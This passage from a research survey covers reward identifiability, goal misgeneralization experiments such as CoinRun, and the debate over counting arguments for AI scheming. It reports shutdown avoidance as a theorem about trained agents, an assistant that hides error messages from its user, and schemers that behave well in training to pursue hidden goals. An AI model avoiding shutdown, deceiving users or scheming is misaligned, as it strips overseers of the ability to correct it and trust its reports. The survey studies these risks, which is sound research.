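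The remaining uncertainty is harmless if every reward function in the set leads to the same answer to the question being studied. Most of these kinds of data are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person ranks three trajectories, and the worst is worth 0 and the best 10. The middle one could be worth 4 or 6. An even chance of the worst or the best is worth 5 on average, so the ranking does not determine whether that gamble is better than the middle trajectory.

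The uncertainty can matter much more if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability in training, and the data show only that its average reward is 5. Later, the probabilities change to 60% and 40%. Rewards of 480 for X and −470 for Y average 5 in training and 100 after the change. Rewards of −520 and 530 also average 5 in training, but −100 after the change. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the reward can depend on the next state, data of this kind put no limit on the average reward of any action whose probabilities have changed. Limiting the size of rewards greatly reduces the uncertainty. If every reward in this example were between 0 and 10, the new average would be between 4 and 6.

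They also note that if the new environment has very different reachable states, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

People who compare trajectories may not see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a software assistant that can hide error messages. When no message appears, the user does not know whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If the user considers both equally likely, comparisons can reveal only their average value. Values of 0 for doing nothing and −10 for hiding a failure have the same average as −5 for each, but hiding a failure is worse than doing nothing only in the first case. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that noisy comparisons determine the optimal policy if people see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues showed that when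 people see only part of it, the remaining ambiguity is sometimes large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results.

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's behaviour depends on its goal. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves just like one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward, so an observer cannot infer both the goal and how competently the agent pursues it from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard models of how behaviour depends on goals are always somewhat wrong for people. They cite impossibility theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for a learner that tries to infer both the goal and how behaviour depends on it.

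### What more environments and demonstrators add

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward function. The first is that some reward functions differ only in their units, like the same price in dollars and in cents, or by a constant, and these differences never affect behaviour. The second is that some reward functions represent different goals, but the agent never has to choose between them in its environment. New environments can remove this second kind of uncertainty.

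In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place x. It might value only x, or it might also value another place y, but less. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, then it must value y for its own sake, and the distances show roughly how much.

An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to work out an agent's rewards. Each experiment can offer the agent choices between many pairs of states at once, so a knockout tournament finds the most valued of d states in about log₂ d rounds, and a similar one finds the least valued. For each state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at a 70% chance of the best state, the reward is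 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the three stages take about 7 experiments each, or 21 in all.

Real experimenters have fewer environments to choose from, so Amin and Singh propose choosing, at each step, the available one that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of consistent reward functions. They describe this as reducing a version space, so it is closely related to query by committee. In simulations on a grid of 100 cells with rewards from 0 to 10, the best result from a single environment still had an error of more than 5 in at least one cell. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this work with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

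Sometimes two environments are enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions and therefore take every action with some probability. In one environment, the reward functions consistent with such a policy are exactly

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

where λ is the weight of the bonus and v can be any function of the state. This leaves one free number per state. With five states and two actions there are ten unknown rewards, but the action probabilities provide only five independent facts.

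The free numbers remain because we cannot distinguish immediate rewards from later ones using the policy alone. Suppose an action gives a reward of x now and y one step later. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves as if the action were worth 10, so x + 0.9y = 10. Another agent with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 behaves as if it were worth 8, so x + 0.5y = 8. These equations give y = 5 and x = 5.5. Cao and colleagues proved that the policies under two sufficiently different discount factors or environments determine the whole reward function up to a constant.

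If the two settings are too similar, small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimates. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two equations differ by only 0.01y, so an error of 0.1 in one measurement changes the estimate of y by 10.

A second, less competent demonstrator can also help narrow down the reward. In the corridor, the first agent's behaviour shows that the left end is worth at most 10. Suppose another agent with the same goal goes left, and the observer knows that this earns at most 1 less than going right. Then 0.9L is at least 8, so the left end is worth between about 8.9 and 10. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows in general that such demonstrators can significantly shrink the feasible set.

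### Planning for the worst reward in the set

When no more data are available, most methods pick one reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action or estimate whose worst result across the whole set is as good as possible. If 𝓡 is the feasible set and loss(r, x) is the cost of choosing x when the true reward is r, the choice is

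the x that minimises max over r in 𝓡 of loss(r, x).

For example, a robot may know that its owner wants it either to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end of the level, but not know which. A policy that fetches the coin and then walks to the end loses little reward under either goal, while a robot that guessed could fail completely.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the idea on a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. They estimated how much she prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions in the feasible set implied values from −0.62 to 1.02 for this preference. The midpoint, 0.2, has the smallest worst-case error, 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in the set could be off by up to 1.64.

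Alice's true preference was 0.39, so the midpoint was wrong by 0.19. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the feedback had not established which policy she prefers. The method is useful here mainly because it shows how little can be inferred from the data. Its guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the feasible set, and it may not be if the feedback contains mistakes.

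### Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown

These methods help a learner or observer who is uncertain about someone else's reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, instead ask how a trained agent would behave if its goal were an unknown member of the set compatible with its training. They define this training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state visited in training. This is the first definition of compatibility, limited to visited states.

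The agent then enters a state that it never visited in training. One action leads to shutdown, a final state whose reward the agent receives once. The other actions lead elsewhere, including to recurring states, which the agent can revisit repeatedly. Rewards are never negative.

Let T be the goal's reward for the shutdown state and C its reward for a recurring state. Let N be the expected number of visits to the recurring state, with later visits discounted by a factor of γ per step. If the agent can reach the recurring state in one step and stay there, N is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The proof requires N to be greater than 1, which is true if γ is close enough to 1.

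1. If shutdown is optimal, its single reward is at least as good as the repeated one, so T ≥ N × C. Since N is greater than 1, T is greater than C.
2. Swap the two rewards. Shutdown now pays C, and the recurring state is worth N × T.
3. N × T is greater than C, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

The first step needs at least one of the two rewards to be positive. If both are zero, the swap changes nothing.

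With n suitable recurring states, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that avoid it. Different swaps put the large reward T in different places, so no two of them produce the same goal. Avoiding goals therefore outnumber shutdown goals by at least n to 1, and their share is at least

n/(n + 1).

With n = 4, the share is 4/5. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 6, the four recurring states have rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and N is 10 for each recurring state. Staying in the best recurring state is worth 4, so the agent shuts down. If shutdown swaps rewards with the 0.1 state, shutdown is worth 0.1 and that recurring state is worth 60, so the agent avoids shutdown. Of the 120 ways to arrange the five rewards among the five states, shutdown is optimal in the 24 where its reward is 6. The agent avoids it in the other 96, which is exactly 80%.

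The share can also be higher. If the five rewards are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, shutdown is worth at most 5 and the best alternative is worth at least 40, so the agent avoids shutdown in all 120 arrangements.

The counting argument comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and survival is best in the other four. The paper's theorem compares goals only with rearranged versions of themselves. Extending it to the whole set of goals requires giving these versions equal weight, as Krakovna and Kramar do by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly from the set.

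Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training.

Negative rewards can reverse the result. Suppose the five rewards are −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, and the agent must either shut down or stay in a recurring state. Staying in a recurring state gives a total of ten times its reward, which is at most −1, while shutdown gives at least −0.5. The agent therefore chooses shutdown in all 120 arrangements of the rewards.

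### Whether rearranged rewards stay compatible

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also requires the rearranged goals to remain in the set under study. Krakovna and Kramar consider this trivially true. They reason that the rewards of unvisited states do not affect the rewards received in training, so rearranging them keeps a goal compatible with training.

But compatibility requires the agent's actions to be *optimal*, which also depends on the reward it could have received elsewhere. In the corridor, the agent goes right and never visits the left end. One goal gives 10 to the right end, 5 to the left end and 20 to an unvisited room that the corridor does not lead to. Going right is optimal under this goal, so the goal is compatible. Swapping the rewards of the room and the left end, both of which are unvisited, makes going left worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Going right is still worth 9, so the new goal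 is incompatible. Skalse and colleagues' result also implies that rewards in unvisited states must not make a route to them better than what the agent did.

Assuming that the agent cannot return to the training states does not solve the problem, because this rules out only routes from the new state to training. Suppose a training state has two exits. The agent always takes the first, which leads to a final state that gives a reward of 5. The second leads to the new state, from which the agent cannot return to training. There it can shut down or stay in one of four recurring states. Consider the five goals that each give a reward of 1 to one of these five states, counting shutdown, and 0 to the other four.

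If the reward of 1 is for shutdown, the second exit is worth 0.9. Taking the first exit is optimal, so the goal is compatible. If the reward is for a recurring state, the second exit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent with that goal would have taken the second exit in training, so the goal is incompatible. Four of the five goals avoid shutdown, and all four are incompatible, so the share of compatible goals that avoid shutdown is zero instead of 80%. The second definition of compatibility excludes the same four goals if only the first exit is rewarded in training, because an agent that pursued any of them would earn no training reward.

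The swaps remain valid if the first exit gives a reward of 10 instead of 5, because the second exit is then never better. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the second exit is worth 99 and the swaps are again invalid. The theorem requires a high discount factor, which also makes this failure more likely.

The proof becomes valid if we also assume that no action available in training can lead, even indirectly, to the states whose rewards are swapped. Those rewards then cannot affect which training actions are optimal, so every swapped goal stays compatible with training. The coin levels satisfy this assumption because the coin does not move during a level and no action takes the agent from a training level to one with the coin elsewhere.

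The assumption is less plausible if the agent could have reached the new situation during training but never did, because its behaviour is then some evidence about its goal. An agent that repeatedly passes by the second exit, knowing where it leads, cannot value the recurring states behind it very highly. A developer could therefore narrow the set of compatible goals by making more places reachable in training, even if the agent never visits them.

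## Experiments that infer or test the goals of trained agents

The proofs describe the goals that training leaves open, but finding out which of them a particular agent pursues takes an experiment. Langosco and colleagues ran the first such experiments in deep reinforcement learning, with small networks that learned to play video games from screen images. They trained agents on CoinRun for 200 million steps with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it.

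### Moving the coin

A level with the coin halfway along works like a query in query by committee, because goals that fit all the training levels imply different moves there. The agents' moves in such levels are evidence against the goal "get the coin" and are consistent with "go right".

The agent's goal is less clear to an observer who records only whether it got the coin, since an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the small difference could come from the first agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. If an agent whose goal was the coin would get it in 95% of levels, one success would favour that goal over "go right" by only 1.6 to 1, while one miss would favour "go right" by about 8 to 1.

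Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with a randomly placed coin in some of the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test levels, and larger shares increased that likelihood further.

Candidate elimination would drop "go right" after one such level. An agent trained on reward gets a much weaker signal. An agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 41% of the random levels, going by the figure in *CoinRun*. With 2% random levels, it would lose only about 0.8% of the available reward, so "go right" would still be near-optimal with a tolerance of 1%. Training nevertheless mostly moved the agents away from "go right", which shows that a goal can be inside the Rashomon set and still be an unlikely result of training.

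Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to pursue coins placed anywhere. Their training levels were also consistent with the goal "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, otherwise go right", so the agents' inductive bias must have favoured the simpler goal.

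A little variety in the goal's position was less effective in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

### Separating the goals that remain

After the coin test, both "go right" and "go to the wall" still fitted the agent's behaviour. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, as "go right" predicts. Assuming the agent had a fixed chance of stopping at the wall, that chance was below 2.6% with 95% confidence.

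The network has a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. Its estimates therefore fit "go to the wall", while the agent's moves fit "go right". Someone who inferred the goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop.

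In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, so "find yellow things" and "find lines" both fitted the training. The researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line. It usually followed colour, going for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young's agents, described earlier, tended to follow shape, so neither preference holds for all networks and environments.

A goal can survive training without fitting the training reward perfectly. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

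All these interpretations assume that the agent has a goal. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to check this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They calculated how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some square, and if it were following a fixed table of reactions to nearby squares. The resulting probability that the path was goal-directed was above 99.9% for a path to the target's former location, and 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

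The researchers generated these paths by rule, so the test shows that the calculation can distinguish the two kinds of failure, but not that the failures of trained networks divide neatly into those kinds. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The CoinRun agents learned a different goal even though their reward was correct. Developers can also write a reward that omits something they care about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one.

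Their example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt and not grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and there is none in the training environment. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average intended reward that a robot would earn in training by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible intended reward. Since no training route crosses lava, the value of lava does not affect V. Rewards that punish lava, ignore it or favour it all fit the evidence equally well, so the robot's uncertainty about lava is as large as it was in the prior.

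The robot must then act under this uncertainty. Suppose each step on dirt has a reward of −1, the direct route has six steps on dirt and two on lava, and a detour has 12 steps on dirt. The robot draws three possible rewards for a step on lava: −10, −1 and 8. The direct route then has a total reward of −26, −8 or 10, with an average of −8, and the detour has a total of −12. A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot maximises the worst-case reward instead, so it takes the detour.

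Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary. If one of two actions is assigned a reward of zero under every possible reward function, the robot will choose it unless the other is better under all of them. The researchers compared several reference points and found that the best was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. This makes the robot fall back on familiar situations when it is uncertain.

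The tests used simulated maps that were 5% lava. The robot stepped on lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, one classifying it as grass and the other as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava and sometimes mistook it for the target.

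The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also requires the set of possible rewards to include a good approximation to the intended one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this set can differ from the set of rewards a designer could write. A designer might choose among a few simple formulas while the robot considers many more.

### Choosing questions about preferences

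Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be key to resolving such uncertainty. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced a way to choose questions. A person compares two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to drive near another car, and the algorithm updates a probability distribution over reward functions. It then generates the pair whose comparison should remove the most volume from that distribution.

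The method has a proven limit on the number of questions it needs. In a driving simulation, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories for those questions.

The measure of volume has a flaw, however, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, identified. Let p be the overall probability, averaged over the possible rewards, that the person chooses the first trajectory. Choosing the first removes a share 1 − p on average and choosing the second removes a share p, so the expected removal is

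p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is largest, at one half, when p is 50%. A question reaches this maximum if it divides the possible rewards into two equal groups, with the answer certain within each group. A question that shows the same trajectory twice also reaches it, because the person can only guess. The answer to that question contains no information. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the method works in practice because the search usually stops at another pair before finding this useless optimum.

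They replaced volume with expected information:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer | reward).

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's own uncertainty. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the even split and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for two identical trajectories. The earlier calculation for query by committee did not need the second term because it assumed that labels contain no errors.

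The second term matters most when the options are nearly alike. Asking whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second may divide the possible rewards evenly, but people can hardly tell the two speeds apart. If they choose the option they prefer only 52% of the time, the answer yields about 0.001 bits. If they do so 90% of the time on an easier question, the answer yields 0.53 bits.

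In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues' questions led to faster learning than questions chosen by volume. People who answered both kinds, in simulations and with a real robot, found the new ones easier to answer. The robot can also stop asking when no available question is expected to provide enough information to justify asking it.

Most of these methods describe a reward as a weighted sum of features that people choose in advance. According to *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, several of them are also highly vulnerable to false answers.

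### Testing an agent with a few questions

A developer can decide whether an agent is acceptable without identifying its exact reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, designed tests that check only whether an agent's reward lies in an acceptable region. They compare such a test to a driving test that any robot could take.

A robot passes if every policy that is optimal for its own reward is also optimal for the person's. This condition is stricter than the one for membership in the feasible reward set, which includes a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for that reward, so a robot with it might behave well but has no incentive to.

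When rewards are weighted sums of known features, inequalities define a region in which every reward passes. For each state, each best action a and each worse action b, they require

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0,

where w contains the robot's weights and Φ the discounted totals of each feature that follow from an action. Suppose both actions lead to the goal, but the best one crosses three white squares and the worse one five, ignoring discounting. The difference is −2 white squares, so the robot must assign white squares a negative reward.

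Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the test can omit them. In one grid, the person's reward was 50 for the goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for water. Two comparisons of trajectories were enough to verify any robot that met the test's assumptions. One checked that the robot preferred the goal to crossing more white squares, and the other that it preferred white squares to water.

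Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch what the robot does, because a robot that is indifferent between two actions might choose the right one during the test and the wrong one later. Brown and colleagues tried several ways to select the states to observe. On random grids, the most accurate method was nearly perfect. It took states from the trajectories that would be most informative for teaching the person's reward.

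The researchers also tested the method in a driving simulation, where the person could not write down a reward but could compare trajectories. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly. One of these tests contained only six questions, but the researchers had to collect 100 preferences to construct it. In a pilot study with real preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Brown and colleagues' strongest theorem covers all environments with the same states and intended reward. A tester who can build any environment needs only two of them to check whether a robot is approximately aligned in all the others. Amin and Singh's method for identifying the whole reward needs more environments as the number of states grows. But each query in Brown and colleagues' theorem reveals the robot's complete policy in an environment, which could include an enormous number of actions.

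These guarantees assume that the robot acts optimally for a single reward. The comparison tests also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. The CoinRun agent would be a difficult case. Its critic assigned high value to the wall, but its moves took it past the wall, so a test of values and a test of actions could give different results for the same network. If a tester's features covered the coin, lava and monsters but not position, no combination of weights could represent "go right".

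### A distribution over a language model's rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied a similar approach to language models. They trained models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the models' output alone. Because they knew the reward used in training, they could compare the recovered one with it.

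For each prompt, they collected one continuation from the original model and one from the detoxified model, each about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They assumed that the detoxified model's text usually had the higher reward. If φ(o) is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent text o, the inferred reward is

R(o) = θ · φ(o),

where θ contains one weight for each number. The method starts with a broad distribution over θ and updates it in five rounds, each with a fifth of the pairs.

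With Llama-3.2-1B, the distribution narrowed in every round. After five rounds, the inferred reward scored the detoxified model's text higher in 75.2% of pairs. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 77.3%. On a second task, where training rewarded helpfulness, both models reached about 73%.

The researchers measured the narrowing by the logarithm of the determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It fell from −196 after one round of inference to −897 after five, but this drop is spread over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the inferred reward has one weight for each, the typical standard deviation of a weight was only about 16% smaller after five rounds than after one.

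The single-round reward was also slightly better at choosing between texts, with 76.0% of pairs correct. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. The narrowing therefore came from more data, more computation or the approximation used, not from dividing the process into rounds.

The approximation can itself make the distribution too narrow, because it treats the weights as independent. When two features always occur together, as the coin and the end of the level did, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. In a simple Gaussian case, suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data are 99 times as informative about it as the prior. The approximation gives the difference between the weights a variance of 0.02, when the correct variance is still 2, as it was before any data. Narrowing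 under this approximation is therefore weak evidence that the data have ruled out the rival goals.

Bou and colleagues also tested whether the distribution could flag unfamiliar texts. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and used the variance of the inferred reward to detect the resulting texts. The variance ranked an affected text above an unaffected one about 87% of the time, compared with about 56% for the toxicity classifier. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data. Some correlation is expected, because the variance and the squared distance are both weighted sums of squared features.

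In their most demanding test, they trained the original model again with the inferred reward. The rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as the classifier did. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". A reward can therefore classify existing texts fairly well and still fail when a model is trained to maximise it, because training produces texts unlike those used to infer the reward.

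The retraining shows that the later rewards are useful substitutes for the classifier on this task, but not that they describe everything the detoxified model pursues. Because the detoxified model is compared only with the original, the method cannot detect goals that both models share. It also treats each continuation as a single action whose reward depends only on the text. Goals about later turns of a conversation, or about the text's effects on a reader, would therefore fall outside the class of rewards considered, however narrow the distribution over those rewards became.

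### Policies that act identically

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) compares trained policies directly instead of inferring their rewards. In the experiment, a simulated taxi must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. A program computed an optimal policy, and 100 neural networks, each with a different random seed, learned to imitate it from the same examples.

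The researchers used a program that calculates every state a policy could reach and the probability of each transition, rather than relying on trial runs, because the same policy can succeed or fail by chance. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. The other 18, which fell into nine groups, did not reliably finish.

Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten input features by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. The rankings differed among the 82 policies. For example, some placed fuel second and others third. All 21 rankings that the paper lists put the end-of-episode flag first, though this flag presumably has little to do with where a taxi should go next. Such rankings show that the networks differ internally, but they may not show which features each network relies on.

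The researchers selected five of the identical policies and increased the number of jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs, in percent.

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 87.5 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
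| Majority vote | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Best use of any policy's action | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No test in the original environment could have distinguished these policies, but their success rates with seven jobs ranged from 0% to 100%. With six or seven jobs, a majority vote did better than a randomly chosen policy, but it did worse with eight. The last row shows that in every state the taxi needed to pass through, at least one of the five policies chose a good action. To benefit from this, a developer would still need a program that knows the new environment and can work out which policy to follow in each state.

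Gross and colleagues include policies in a Rashomon set only if they behave identically and differ internally. This definition is much narrower than one based on near-equal reward. Two taxis that completed every job by different routes of equal length could earn the same reward, but they would not belong to the same set. A taxi that succeeded 99% of the time would also not belong in a set with one that always succeeded. The definition also excludes policies with the same feature ranking, although they too might behave differently after a shift.

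The experiment does not show that the taxi policies had different goals. They learned by imitation, without any reward, and the extra jobs gave the job counter values absent from their training, so they may have failed for lack of competence. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agents stayed competent after the shift, and Langosco and colleagues report that their behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. Changing the seed thus greatly affected how well the taxi policies performed after a shift, but had little effect on the apparent goal of the CoinRun agents.

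## The dispute over which compatible goal training selects

Experiments can test an agent that already exists. To predict an agent's goal before anyone trains it, some researchers count the goals that are compatible with training. Their inference has three steps:

1. Most goals compatible with training have some property X.
2. Training is about equally likely to produce an agent with any of these goals.
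3. A trained agent's goal therefore probably has property X.

A proof can sometimes establish step 1. Step 2 is harder to defend because it uses a count of the goals that fit to predict which one training will produce.

### Counting schemers

The best-known argument of this kind concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training to serve an ulterior goal. A system might scheme if it understood it was in training and expected good behaviour to protect its goal or bring it power later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) illustrates the argument with a model that earns reward for getting gold coins in each training episode.

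A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. Its goal could be gold coins in the episode, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these could give it a reason to collect the coins for now. Many more goals therefore lead to high reward with scheming than without it. The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, is that this makes training likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

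Carlsmith himself has reservations about this version, because it treats training as a uniform draw from the individual models that earn high reward. He compares this to guessing where a man went for dinner by counting restaurants. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the man may have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Training could likewise favour non-schemers as a class, however few there are.

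Even if scheming goals vastly outnumber other goals, training might easily avoid them. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration, and each step can halve the number of remaining goals. Avoiding a schemer then takes only 100 extra steps, and a very large training run may have more than a million. The extra steps help only if non-schemers have some advantage in training, such as not having to use computation to plan a deception.

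The version that persuades Carlsmith is the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, the possibility that it produces a schemer deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal, but the number of goals still matters in it. He would give less weight to a model that behaves well because it wants its developers to get a raise, since that possibility involves only one odd goal.

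### The objection that networks generalise

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists blog, 2024) that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training data can do almost anything on new cases. There are therefore far more memorising functions, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce one.

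Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions correctly answer all 992 problems in the training data, and a typical one is right on only one in 19,999 of the other problems. By a standard approximation, the share that gets more than half of the other problems right is about one in 10^185,000,000. Yet networks trained on such problems do generalise. Wider networks also usually generalise better, although the count predicts that larger networks should generalise worse because they can express more functions.

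The arithmetic is the same as in the half-and-half result for unrestricted rules, but with 19,999 possible labels instead of two. Belrose and Pope argue that it is a very bad way to predict what training produces.

Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new cases, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained normally scored 98.5%, although many of the bad solutions lay close to the good one in the space of weights.

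### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice, they say, because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to often stop balanced on a corner.

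The principle also gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. They mention the well-known example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 1 centimetre. These cubes have a volume below 1 cubic centimetre, out of a maximum of 8, so if every volume is equally likely, they make up only an eighth of the total.

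The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle of indifference to the most fundamental variables, those that explain the others. This could rescue the argument about scheming. If an AI system stored its goal in a separate component and the rest of the system carried out that goal, the goal would explain the behaviour. We could then be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours, and the comparison with memorising networks would fail.

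Belrose and Pope deny that goals are separate parts of a mind in this sense. In their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may summarise the result as a goal. They add that even an explicit internal objective can be a poor guide to behaviour. For example, a hospital system might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick a plan that exploits the classifier's flaws, such as one to clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital to prevent lawsuits.

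Belrose later explained that this part of the case is a fallback, because if the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails regardless of what goals are.

### What Carlsmith, Hubinger and Byrnes dispute

In the discussion of the post, Carlsmith disputes the step from "counting gave the wrong answer about memorisation" to "scheming is very unlikely". He thinks it would have been reasonable to give memorisation substantial weight before anyone had evidence about neural networks. If the city also had ten cinemas for every golf course and we found out that Bob went golfing, we would learn what he likes to do in his free time but little about where he ate.

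To conclude that scheming is unlikely, one would have to name something that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers, because they can have very simple goals. Carlsmith also disputes the view that goals are only summaries of behaviour. For example, when a person buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, that goal helps explain the purchase.

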